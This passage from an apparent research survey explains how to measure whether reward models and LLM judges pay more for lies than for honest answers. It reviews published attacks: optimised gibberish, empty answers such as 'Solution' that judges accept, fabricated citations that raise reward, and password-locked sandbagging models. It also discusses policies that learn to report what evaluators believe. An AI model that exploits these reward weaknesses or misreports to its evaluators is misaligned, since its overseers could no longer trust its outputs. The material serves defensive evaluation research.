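Solving for one bidder at one set of values took between 0.03 and 26 seconds on average in the two-item auctions. The slowest version allowed products in the payments and had no special training for its ReLU units. The largest auctions had three items and took an average of 161 seconds with two bidders and 72 seconds with three. More items slow the solver down because each adds a bid to search over, whereas the rivals' bids are fixed. At 72 seconds each, the 10,000 test cases that Dütting and colleagues used would take about 200 hours for a single bidder.

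Each certificate covers only one bidder at one set of values. Averaging certificates over a sample removes the search error but not the sampling error, and rare cases can matter. The average certified gains in the two-item auctions were between 0.004 and 0.019, but a few sets of values had gains of about 0.1.

In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) prove a result for all possible bids at once, which they can do because they sell a single item. A single-item auction can be made exactly incentive compatible if a winner who raises her bid always still wins, by charging her the lowest bid that would have won. Their integer programs treat everyone's bids as variables and search for a case where a bidder wins with one bid and loses with a higher one. If the solver proves no such case exists, the gain from misreporting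 is zero for every combination of values.

This takes 25 programs for five bidders. Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues verified have two layers of 20 units. They also built a version of RegretNet with two layers of 50, and verifying it took 21 to 100 minutes for each of ten five-bidder auctions. All ten passed, but their revenue averaged slightly less than that of a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price. Guo and colleagues say that violations of strategyproofness inflate the original RegretNet's revenue. But they tuned their own version very little, which may also have lowered its revenue, so the low revenue doesn't reliably show the size of that inflation.

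### What carries over to reward models

If an untruthful answer scores higher than the truthful one, the difference is a lower bound on the largest possible gain, however weak the search that found it. A restricted search that uses little compute can therefore show that a larger search missed some of the gain, as the single-item bound did for ALGnet. Simple edits to truthful answers show the same thing if they gain more than a long optimisation does. The learning rate, starts and steps should also be reported with any gain, since changing them changed the auction figures by factors of up to about 35.

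RegretFormer is a warning for developers who find high-scoring lies, retrain the reward model to score them lower, and then measure again with the same search. The measured gain can then fall much faster than the true one. ALGnet's misreporter closely resembles a policy trained on a reward model's scores, because both are networks that learn which reports increase their reward.

Gradient ascent itself carries over less well to written answers. Any small change to a bid gives another possible bid, but a small change to the numbers that represent a word usually doesn't give another word. An auction tester also draws the true values, so she knows which bid is honest and can count every other bid as a lie. For written answers, someone has to decide what the policy believes and which answers contradict it.

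The certificates are even harder to transfer. They cover networks with at most a few hundred units, while reward models often have billions of parameters. Most reward models also use softmax in their attention layers, the function that Curry and colleagues had to replace. Guo and colleagues could prove a gain of zero only because, for a single item, a simple condition on who wins is enough to guarantee it. No equivalent condition is known for written answers.

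The auction results also don't give a standard factor for scaling up a measured gain. With two items, ALGnet's search found up to 99% of the exact gain, while RegretFormer's found as little as 0.2% of the gain that the guided search found.

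## How would one measure the gain for a learned reward model?

Nobody appears to have published an ε for a language-model reward model. Jiang and colleagues prove one for their system of web summaries, but they designed the scoring rule and could derive the bound from its formula.

The six steps below combine methods that researchers published for other purposes. They are not an established protocol. For each prompt, the tester wants to estimate

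gain = highest score of an untruthful answer − highest score of a truthful answer.

The gain is the highest reward for a misreport minus the highest reward for an honest response. The baseline is a maximum because a policy can usually state what it believes in many ways, whereas a bidder has only one honest bid. A negative gain means that the best honest response scores higher than the best misreport by that amount.

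### Step 1: Fix what the policy believes

The cleanest way to measure the gain is to use prompts with evidence from which the right belief can be calculated. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) does this with a set of tasks called the Bayesian-witness benchmark. In each task, one of two equally likely states is true, and the prompt gives clues of stated strength about which one. Suppose one clue is four times as likely under state A as under B, and another is twice as likely under B as under A. The odds of A are then 2 to 1, so the policy should believe A with 67% probability.

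If a user then insists on B, and the prompt states that this user is right 80% of the time, the odds of A fall to 1 to 2 and B becomes the truthful answer. If the prompt states that the user is right only half the time, the objection carries no information and A is still the truthful answer. Because the prompt states the user's accuracy, the tester knows whether the objection is evidence or only pressure.

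The models reply with an answer, a confidence level and an optional caveat. Yang and Yeung used the tasks to see how small open models with three to eight billion parameters respond to pressure. They did not score the replies with a reward model, but a tester could. Two answers, 101 confidence levels and the choice of whether to include a caveat give only 404 possible replies in a fixed wording, so she could score them all instead of searching.

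The calculated probability is what a perfect reasoner would believe, but the policy may believe something else. Before any pressure was applied, a seven-billion-parameter model gave the right answer 98% of the time, but its stated confidence was off by 11 percentage points on average. Yang and Yeung therefore record each model's reply without pressure first and measure later changes against it.

Another approach is to train a piece of knowledge into the model. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) assembled five settings in which Claude models lie. In one, they trained a model to follow instructions written in a letter-shift cipher and to deny knowing about them. The model obeys new instructions in the same cipher, so it can evidently read the cipher, and its denials are lies. This setting suits measuring the gain from misreporting well,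 because a reward model that can't read the cipher knows less than the policy, as human raters often do.

In some of their other settings, it is less clear what the model knows. They trained one model to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contains a password. It is unclear whether this model believes the wrong answers it gives without the password. When they had it continue such conversations, it reported errors in wrong solutions 77% of the time, but also in correct solutions 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues say they could not always be confident in their labels, even though they chose settings where the lies should be obvious.

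For ordinary prompts, the tester has to ask the model what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) contains 1,500 examples that pressure a model to state a falsehood. To establish the model's belief, it asks about the same fact three times without pressure, and adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief on that point, and a tester measuring the gain would drop the prompt. One of the benchmark's six categories needs no such questions because the system prompt gives the model the facts privately, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains.

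However the tester fixes the belief, the reward model should get exactly the information it gets in training. If training withholds the evidence, as Wen and colleagues withheld their stories, the test should too.

### Why asking cannot always work

Asking a model without pressure reveals what it believes only if it answers honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training on feedback about a model's behaviour cannot guarantee honest answers.

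Suppose developers train a model to say whether code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback, and every verdict in training is right. Two policies then earn the maximum reward: reporting whether the code is correct, and reporting what the engineer would conclude. They differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch, which the training data don't include. Unless something else in the training method favors the first policy, training may produce the second. The problem is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, because then only the second policy earns the maximum reward.

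In this second case, the misreporting gain is as large as possible. The reward in their model is 1 for the answer the evaluator believes and 0 for any other. So when the policy knows that the evaluator is wrong, the honest answer earns 0 and the false answer the evaluator believes earns 1.

A policy of the second kind may also give the engineer's answer when the tester asks neutrally. She would then record a belief that the policy does not hold, and swap the truthful and untruthful answers. A gain of 0.5 from misreporting would appear in her results as −0.5, and she would wrongly conclude that the reward model favors honesty by a comfortable margin.

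The theorem shows that correct feedback alone can't rule out a dishonest model, not that training will produce one. It also doesn't cover training methods that favour honest models for some other reason. For future work, Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. They also suggest testing elicitation methods on models with hidden knowledge, which is close to what Wang and colleagues do. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model with enough information believes the truth. For questions that the policy can certainly answer, the tester can therefore use the correct answer as the policy's belief.

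Prompts where the tester supplied the facts are therefore the better basis for the main result. She can use elicited beliefs to measure the gain on more ordinary prompts, but she should report those results separately.

### Step 2: Decide which answers are untruthful

The tester now needs a rule for sorting answers. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a language model reads each answer and extracts what it asserts about one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A program then compares that assertion with the recorded belief. On 150 examples that people also labelled, the automated result agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. When the policy has private knowledge, Wang and colleagues give the judging model the hidden fact, such as the decoded instruction.

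Definitions of lying differ on whether it requires intent. *The MASK Benchmark* requires an intention to mislead, and its prompts are written to imply one. Wang and colleagues count any statement that the model believes to be false, even if the user asked for a false statement. The definition without intent fits a reward model better, because a reward model scores only the text. With that definition, the tester should leave out prompts that request a falsehood, such as a wrong quiz answer, because a false answer to those prompts should score high.

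Omissions are harder to classify. Suppose a coding assistant has run ten tests and one failed. "All ten tests pass" is false, while "Nine tests pass" is true but leaves out what the user most needs to know. "The results look encouraging" makes almost no specific claim. *The MASK Benchmark* counts only explicit falsehoods as lies and records evasive answers separately. Counting omissions as truthful can only raise the baseline and lower the gain, while counting them as untruthful can only raise the gain. It's better to keep omissions separate and compare both them and falsehoods with the fully truthful answers. The overall gain from misreporting is then the larger of the two gains.

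Overstated confidence should also be its own group. A policy that is 70% confident in a claim misreports if it says "certainly", and the tester has to choose how large a discrepancy counts, such as 10 percentage points. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares reward-model scores for answers with and without hedging. One reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored a wrong answer higher with hedging than without it in only 0.7% to 10% of cases across four question sets. On grade-school mathematics, a hedged correct answer outscored an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. These figures are not misreporting gains, because the paper sorts answers by correctness rather than by what a policy believes. But they suggest that a test limited to outright falsehoods would miss a common way for misreports to score well.

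The tester should also record understated confidence, because a reward may penalise it differently from overstated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a family of rewards that are highest when the stated confidence equals the belief, but that penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence. With the family's parameter k set to 9, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer with full confidence, a policy that is 50% sure of its answer loses about 0.017 by stating 70%, but 0.027 by stating 30%. A small error in a learned copy of this reward could therefore make overstating confidence more rewarding than honesty more easily than it could for understating.

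Only the highest-scoring answer of each kind affects the result, so the tester doesn't need to label every answer. For each prompt, the tester can rank the answers by score and have a judge that doesn't see the scores label them from the top down until it has found one of each kind. People can then check those answers by hand. With 500 prompts and two kinds of answer, that means reading 1,000 answers.

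### Step 3: Search for the best truthful answer too

In an invented example, the coding assistant's plain truthful answer, "One of the ten tests fails," scores 2.1. The best truthful answer that a search finds gives the same facts in neat sections with a confident summary, and scores 3.4. The best untruthful answer has a similar layout but claims that all ten tests pass, and scores 3.9.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
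|---|---|---|
| Naive gain | 3.9 − 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Style | 3.4 − 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Matched gain | 3.9 − 3.4 | 0.5 |

The naive gain compares an optimised lie with an unoptimised truthful answer. Most of it comes from style, which the policy could improve without saying anything false. The matched gain of 0.5 is the lie's advantage when both answers are optimised equally. It is more relevant to training, because a policy under optimisation won't keep giving the plain truthful answer.

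*SteerRM* (2026) isolates the part of the style effect that comes from formatting. It uses pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain text and the other in Markdown, and defines the difference in their scores as the format-induced gap. A tester could use such pairs to measure how much of the 1.3 comes from headings and bullet points.

To measure the effect of the false claim itself, one can ask a language model to make a truthful answer false and change nothing else, then ask it to make the result true again, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes the second rewrite because the model also fixes typos and tidies the prose, so comparing the original with the first rewrite can mislead. Suppose a truthful answer with typos scores 2.1, its false rewrite scores 2.9, and the second rewrite, which restores the truth, scores 2.6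 (these numbers are also invented). The fairer comparison is between the two rewrites, since both are tidy, and it gives 0.3 for the falsehood. Comparing the false rewrite with the original gives 0.8, but 0.5 of that comes from the tidying.

Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute being studied. The second assumption could fail here, for instance if a confident tone adds more to a false answer than to a true one. Their method also estimates an average effect, whereas the gain depends on the best answers. The method is therefore a useful check on the matched gain but can't replace it.

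The search over lies and the search over truthful answers must try the same number of candidates, because the highest score rises with the number tried. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on truth and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 10 answers scores about 1.5 above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A tester who tried 1,000 lies and 10 truthful answers would report a gain of about 1.7, even though lying gains nothing.

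Drawing 1,000 answers from the policy doesn't solve this problem. If the policy lies 1% of the time, she gets about 990 truthful answers and 10 lies, and the same reward model would appear to favour the truth by 1.7. She has to either keep sampling until she has enough lies or ask the policy to argue for each claim in turn. Either way, the reward model should score every answer as a reply to the original prompt.

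### Step 4: Choose how to search

*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest option. The tester draws n answers of each kind from the policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. It requires no training or access to the reward model's internals.

It also shows how far the policy would have to move to give such answers. Many papers state that choosing the best of n answers changes the policy by a KL divergence of exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. If a policy gives only two answers, each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. The formula is close to exact when n is not too large and every answer is improbable, as is typical of long texts.

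The bound is 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each further increase of 2.3 requires about ten times as many samples, so best-of-n becomes a very inefficient way to explore unusual answers. The tester would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer with a probability of one in a million.

Restricting the search to lies increases the KL divergence from the starting policy. If that policy lies 1% of the time, always choosing the best of 1,000 lies gives a divergence of up to 10.5, of which 5.9 comes from choosing the best and 4.6 (log 100) from always lying. Choosing the best of 1,000 truthful answers gives a divergence of up to about 5.9. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the penalty is therefore about 0.46 larger for the lie, which nearly cancels a matched gain of 0.5. This agrees with the odds formula for the KL penalty, under which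 lies would rise to 60% of answers rather than 100%.

A policy trained on the reward can find answers that the starting policy almost never gives. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) uses reinforcement learning to search for poor answers that a target reward model overrates. If the target model's score is above average for the prompt, the search policy's reward is that score minus a multiple of a second reward model's score. Otherwise, the reward is much lower. The second model is a substitute for a judge of quality.

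To search for misreports, the tester could replace the second reward model with the judge from Step 2:

search reward = score if the judge labels the answer untruthful, and −C otherwise,

with C large enough that a truthful answer never earns more. A second run with the labels swapped finds the truthful baseline. Both runs should start from the same policy and use the same number of updates. The main risk is that the search policy learns to fool the judge instead of the reward model, for example with answers that are technically true but that the judge marks as false. Checking the winners by hand is particularly important here.

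*Guided rewriting* starts from a good answer and asks a language model for specific changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses GPT-4o to make minimal changes to the rejected answer in a pair. The changes add a superficial cue that a reward model might overrate, but keep the answer's meaning and quality the same. A tester could apply the same list of cues to truthful and untruthful answers, and have the language model reverse a single claim in the best truthful answer.

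| Search | Main cost | What it can reach | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n scored answers of each kind per prompt | Answers the policy already gives at least once in about n tries | Rare answers |
| Trained policy | Two training runs, which then cover many prompts | Answers far from the policy's usual ones | Answers that never come up in training |
| Guided rewriting | A few model calls per prompt | False versions of good truthful answers | Tricks that nobody thought to request |

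A verified answer counts no matter which method found it, so the tester can pool the results of all three searches and take the highest score of each kind. Any measurement should include best-of-n, because it is the only one of the three that also shows how likely the current policy is to find the lie.

### Step 5: Put the gain in units that mean something

A matched gain of 0.5 could be small or large, depending on the reward model's scale. One can account for this by dividing the gain by the standard deviation of the scores of ordinary answers. If that standard deviation is 0.5, the best lie scores one standard deviation higher than the best truth. Bukharin and colleagues do something similar when they normalise their reward models to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

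The tester should calculate this standard deviation among answers to the same prompt, because the policy never chooses between answers to different prompts. Scores also vary between prompts, because some questions get higher scores whatever the answer. If the standard deviation over all prompts were 2, the same gain would look like only a quarter of a standard deviation.

The other unit is a preference probability. The usual training method for reward models assumes that raters prefer the higher-scoring of two answers with probability

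1/(1 + exp(−gap)).

A gap of 0.5 therefore means that raters are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. In the invented example, the naive gain of 1.8 would suggest that raters prefer the lie 86% of the time, while the matched gain gives 62%. A preference rate is easier to explain than a standard deviation, but the conversion works only if the reward model was trained this way and nobody has rescaled its scores since. The rate is also a prediction, which may be badly wrong for the unusual answers that a search finds.

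The results should also include the raw gain, because the effect of a KL penalty depends on the ratio of the raw gain to β.

### Step 6: Report the spread, the maximum and the curve

A single average would hide most of what the tester learned. Suppose that, over 500 prompts, the truth scores 0.4 higher than a lie on the median prompt, a lie scores higher on 50 prompts, and the largest gain from lying is 2.6. The average gain could easily be negative, even though the policy would score higher by lying on one prompt in ten. If she wants an average, she should count negative gains as zero, so that a large loss from lying on one prompt can't offset a gain on another. That average corresponds to the ex ante version of ε and the maximum to the interim version, although the maximum over 500 prompts is only a lower bound on the maximum over all prompts.

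She should also plot the gain against the search budget. All three rows below are invented, and the last continues the coding assistant example.

| Answers of each kind | Best truthful | Best untruthful | Matched gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.8 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

With 10 answers of each kind, the truth appears to score higher than the lie. With 1,000, the lie scores much higher and the gain is still rising, so there is no reason to treat 0.5 as the maximum. The tester can measure the gain at smaller budgets by taking random subsets of the 1,000 answers she already has.

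The curve describes the policy at one point in its training. A frozen reward model's scores do not change, but the policy may become better at producing truthful answers that score well. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how much this can matter when a program calculates the reward and no search is necessary. Models had to say whether a statement followed from a set of rules. Saying that it did earned b without any proof, even when the claim was false. Correctly saying that it didn't earned r, but only if the model also gave a complete list of what did follow. If the model gets this list right with probability p, its expected gain from bluffing is b − pr.

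They trained one model with pr at 95% of b, so the gain from bluffing was initially 5% of b. In all four runs, honesty fell at first and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because the model became better at writing valid lists. In four control runs, they rewarded honest answers at random, keeping the average reward at its starting level, so writing better lists did not increase the reward. Honesty collapsed in all four. The gain from bluffing was the same at the start of all eight runs, so distinguishing them would have required repeated measurements during training.

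The prompts should also include cases where the tempting answer is true. In a version of their test that used computer code, a model could bluff by calling a buggy program correct. When the honest answer, backed by a working counterexample, received three times the average reward of this bluff, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A tester who used only buggy programs would have seen a wide margin for honesty and missed this error.

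## What have searches against reward models found?

Several research teams have searched for answers that reward models overrate, usually to make training more robust. Most looked for bad answers with high scores. A bad answer may be nonsensical, badly written, harmful or empty without being untruthful, so a large score gain in these experiments isn't necessarily a gain from misreporting.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

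In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of how well reward models tell good answers from worse ones. They trained a policy using only the reward model's scores, with no KL penalty, and let the search go beyond natural language. For comparison, they also scored strings of random tokens and GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts. They ran two versions of the search and repeated both on a second reward model from the same series, built on Qwen.

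| Text scored | Average score, Llama-based model | Average score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Search, version A | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Search, version B | 43.78 | 14.81 |

The search produced gibberish, with fragments of several languages and many repetitions. On the Llama-based model, 97.6% of the version A texts and all 800 of the version B texts scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random strings scored low, so the reward model doesn't overrate nonsense in general. Before training, version B's texts averaged −18.15, so the high scores came from the optimisation.

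The scores also depended on length. When Zhang and colleagues cut the version A texts from 2,048 tokens to 1,792, the average score fell from above 30 to about 7. At every shorter length they tried, the average was below GPT-5's, so a search limited to shorter texts might have made this reward model look much safer.

Version B outscores GPT-5 by an average of 26.3 points. Under the usual conversion to preference probabilities, raters would choose GPT-5's answer about four times in a trillion. Nobody would expect that of real raters, so the conversion is meaningless for text this strange.

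The lead shows that the gain over all strings is very large, but this is weak evidence about lying, because gibberish contains no claims. The comparison is also uneven, since Zhang and colleagues optimised the gibberish but not the GPT-5 answers. The same kind of search might find a text that contains a true statement and scores just as high.

### Readable answers that are merely bad

Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy to search, but theirs started from ordinary answers and used a second reward model to steer towards poor quality. They count the search as successful if the target reward model scores one of two answers to the same prompt higher, while a more reliable judge prefers the other.

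They attacked three leading reward models and used three kinds of judge. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded according to each.

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human judges assessed 50 samples per method, so their figures for the last two models have standard errors of five to six percentage points. They judged that two simpler searches succeeded only 13% to 24% of the time. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other trained a policy on the reward for three times the duration that gave the best results.

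The judges disagreed most about the 70-billion-parameter model. Human judges counted 83% of the attempts as successes, compared with 24% with Llama 405B as the judge. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the answers may fool an automated judge too. They also used a strict rule for automated judges, counting a preference only if it held in both orders of presentation. A tester who uses a language model to label misreports could undercount them for similar reasons.

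A separate test used small reward models trained to imitate a large one, which served as the standard of quality. The test also applied a stricter definition of failure, requiring an answer to score above average on the small model and nearly two standard deviations below average on the large one. The search found such an answer for every test prompt, while the overtrained policy produced one for only 1.3%. Many of that policy's answers were good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. A search designed to find bad answers can therefore find failures that ordinary training on the same reward rarely produces.

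Of the three leading reward models, one gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. None of these flaws is in itself a misreport. An answer without punctuation can be entirely true, and repeating a question makes no claim about its answer. Some of the other answers the searches found may have contained falsehoods, but the judges compared quality and did not sort the answers by truthfulness.

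Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for answers that a reward model scores too low or too high. They started from pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other, and generated new versions of each. A new version of the preferred answer counted as a failure if it scored below the original rejected answer, and a new version of the rejected answer counted as one if it scored above the original preferred answer. Each new version had to stay in the same class as its original, which in their tests mostly meant that harmless answers stayed harmless and harmful ones stayed harmful.

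Their search builds an answer word by word, choosing from the likely next words one that pushes the score in the wrong direction. They tested it on a seven-billion-parameter reward model they had trained on two public datasets about helpfulness and harm. The search found underrated good answers more often than random changes or prompts based on a list of likely weaknesses did, but it had no such advantage for overrated bad answers. Allowing less likely words turned up more overrated bad answers but made the text less readable.

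In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The reward model gave 0.73 to a response suggesting cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules, and −3.56 to a refusal. This counts as a failure because the refusal is the harmless answer. But the refusal is also long, rambling and full of misspellings, and many people would rate it lower for that.

Underrated answers matter less for the misreporting gain than overrated ones. Underrating a truthful answer doesn't change the gain if another truthful answer is scored correctly, whereas one overrated lie is enough to raise it. Pathmanathan and Huang sorted answers mainly by harmfulness, but truthful instructions for a crime are harmful and a false reassurance can be harmless, so their results don't show whether lies score well.

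### What changed after retraining on the finds

Both teams then added what they had found to the reward model's training data and trained a new model from scratch. This resembles RegretNet's penalty in auctions, which reduces the gains that its own search can find.

Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of the answers their search found with ordinary answers that scored above average. They marked the ordinary answer as better in every pair, without asking people to check. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs, searched against it, and repeated this. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

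Retraining also improved the policies later trained on the reward. With human preference data, they kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The retrained reward model's accuracy on an older version of RewardBench hardly changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%. Two rounds tripled the compute used, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 examples from the search made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

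The fresh search, however, was of the same kind, so it will miss any answer that both of its reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Its failure after two rounds shows that retraining removed the errors this method can find, but a different method might find others.

Pathmanathan and Huang generated new versions for only the 5% of their training pairs that the reward model ranked correctly by the widest margin. According to the dataset sizes they report, this added 10% to the data, or two new pairs for each chosen pair. They say they kept only the versions that fooled the reward model, so either nearly every attempt succeeded or the totals include failed attempts.

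The new reward model was slightly less accurate than the original on unaltered test pairs, scoring 62.7% instead of 63.3% on one dataset and 67.0% instead of 68.8% on the other. The robustness tests altered the answers in four fixed ways: padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. The new model's accuracy generally fell less than the original's, though not under capitalisation. These tests show that the benefit extends to some changes outside the added data. Because the changes were fixed, the tests don't show whether repeating the search on the new model would find fewer failures.

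Retraining from scratch mattered, because when Pathmanathan and Huang adjusted the existing reward model on the finds alone, its accuracy on the second dataset fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, hardly better than guessing. A developer who tried to remove a reward for lying this way could measure only a small gain from lying, but in a reward model that no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

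Some training methods replace the reward model's score with a reward of 1 or 0 from a language-model judge, which checks the policy's answer against a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a flaw in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only a short opening, such as the word "Solution", which the judge accepted as correct.

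They then tested ten answers without content, including a blank space, punctuation marks and openings like this one, on five sets of reasoning problems. The judges date from mid-2025 or earlier.

| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one answer on one problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
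| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Existing specialised judge (7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Retrained judge (7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last two rows use the same base model. The existing judge was trained on 160,000 graded answers. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples that contained only the first sentence of a solution, marked them as wrong, and trained a new judge on everything. The false acceptance rate fell from 1.1% to 0.1%, and agreement with human graders stayed about the same. Most of the difference between the new judge and a general model such as GPT-4o therefore comes from the original 160,000 examples.

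None of the ten test answers appeared in the added data, so the improvement extended to answers the judge was not trained on. But Zhao and colleagues chose these ten in advance, and a search aimed at the new judge might find others. By looking for phrases similar in meaning to the ones that worked, they showed that finding more can be easy. One such phrase, "mental process", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of grade-school mathematics problems.

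Other remedies were less dependable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts cut Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3% on one problem set, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.8% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics. Showing the judge only the answer and the reference, without the question, lowered Qwen2.5-72B's rate on grade-school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. This helped much less on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to grade the answer.

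An empty answer gains nothing if the policy has the correct answer and the judge accepts it, because an honest answer then already earns the maximum of 1. If the policy doesn't have the correct answer, an honest "I don't know" should earn 0 because it won't match the reference, while an empty answer may earn 1. The policy can then gain by being evasive without asserting anything false.

A wrong answer that the judge accepts would be closer to a lie than an empty answer is. On a difficult set of human-checked verdicts, the retrained judge was right 84.4% of the time and GPT-4o 84.3%. The errors include both rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones, so these figures don't give the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward. They do show that a judge can learn to reject almost all empty answers and still misjudge many answers with content.

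### Comparing true answers with false ones

*RewardBench 2* includes a factuality test in which a reward model has to score an accurate answer above inaccurate ones. Some of the inaccurate answers are ordinary mistakes by language models, and others come from models told to include subtle errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers by accuracy and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the result. The benchmark leaves out the roughly 30% of cases where they disagreed.

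Reward models did worst when all the inaccurate answers were ordinary mistakes, so they seem to detect deliberate errors more easily. This is mildly encouraging, because a deliberate error is more likely than an ordinary mistake to contradict what the model believes. But testers who produce lies by asking a language model to falsify a truthful answer may get lies that are unusually easy to catch. The difference was small, however, and reward models that did well on one mixture of errors also did well on the others. The test also doesn't search for the highest-scoring inaccurate answer, which measuring the gain from misreporting would require.

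*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses a reward model based on Qwen3-32B to score five closely matched, handwritten answers to a question about the capital of Italy. The correct answer, "Rome", scored highest. Adding the true nickname "The Eternal City" lowered the score at first, but it partly recovered by the end of the phrase. Adding the false nickname "The City of Love" also lowered the score. The example covers only one easy question.

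A reward can also be exploitable without favouring lies. *FactGRPO*, a reward meant to make long answers more factual, depends mainly on how many claims an answer makes and how many of them have support. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds that a true claim counts the same whether or not it is relevant to the question, so adding true but irrelevant claims raises the reward. A matched baseline would allow the truthful answer the same padding, so padding alone would give a lie no advantage.

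*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a judge with a misreporting gain built in. The judge's instructions are to give 1 to a reply that supports the user's belief, even if the belief is wrong, 0 to a polite correction and −1 to an insult. When the user is wrong and the policy knows it, agreeing should therefore score 1 more than politely correcting them. This gives testers a case where they know roughly what a search should find, but it doesn't show how common such gains are in ordinary reward models.

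### A false citation that pays

*HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to measuring a misreporting gain. It studies agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of passages and citing what they found. The reward is the sum of scores for the answer's quality, support in the evidence and format, minus costs and penalties.

They took finished runs and replaced a citation with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved, leaving the searches and the answer unchanged. A citation is supposed to report what the agent found, so the altered run contains a misreport that can be checked against the search record. The original run is nearly identical but lacks the misreport. For each run, they tried up to eight replacement passages that shared words with the question and answer, and rescored the altered versions.

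On average, even the best of the eight replacements lowered the reward by 0.489. But in 6.66% of cases it scored at least as well as the original. The largest gain was 0.814, which is substantial given that the weights on the three positive parts of the reward add up to 2.5. With another way of ranking passages, a larger search budget raised the share of such cases from 4.4% with one replacement to 13.7% with sixteen.

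Liu and colleagues then added a penalty of 1.2 for citing a passage that the agent had not retrieved. Every replacement in the test triggers this penalty and none of the originals does, so each gain falls by exactly 1.2. The largest becomes

0.814 − 1.2 = −0.386.

No replacement received a higher reward. With 593 independent questions and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/593), or about 0.5%. The bound applies to similar questions and replacements generated the same way. It is not a certified upper bound on the gain from every possible false citation.

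After more penalties were added, some false citations again earned more reward than the original ones. One penalty subtracted 0.8 from the reward if the agent cited a passage that the dataset's annotators had not marked as supporting the answer. In the run with the largest gain, the original citation triggered this penalty and the false one did not, so the gain from lying became −0.386 + 0.8 = 0.414.

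| Reward | Gain from the false citation in this run | Share of runs where the best replacement at least tied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.814 | 6.66% |
| With the penalty of 1.2 | −0.386 | 0% |
| With the further penalties | 0.414 | 3.37% |

The reward in the last row penalizes false citations more on average than the one above it, with a mean change of −2.13 compared with −1.69, so a developer choosing by the average would have picked the worse reward.

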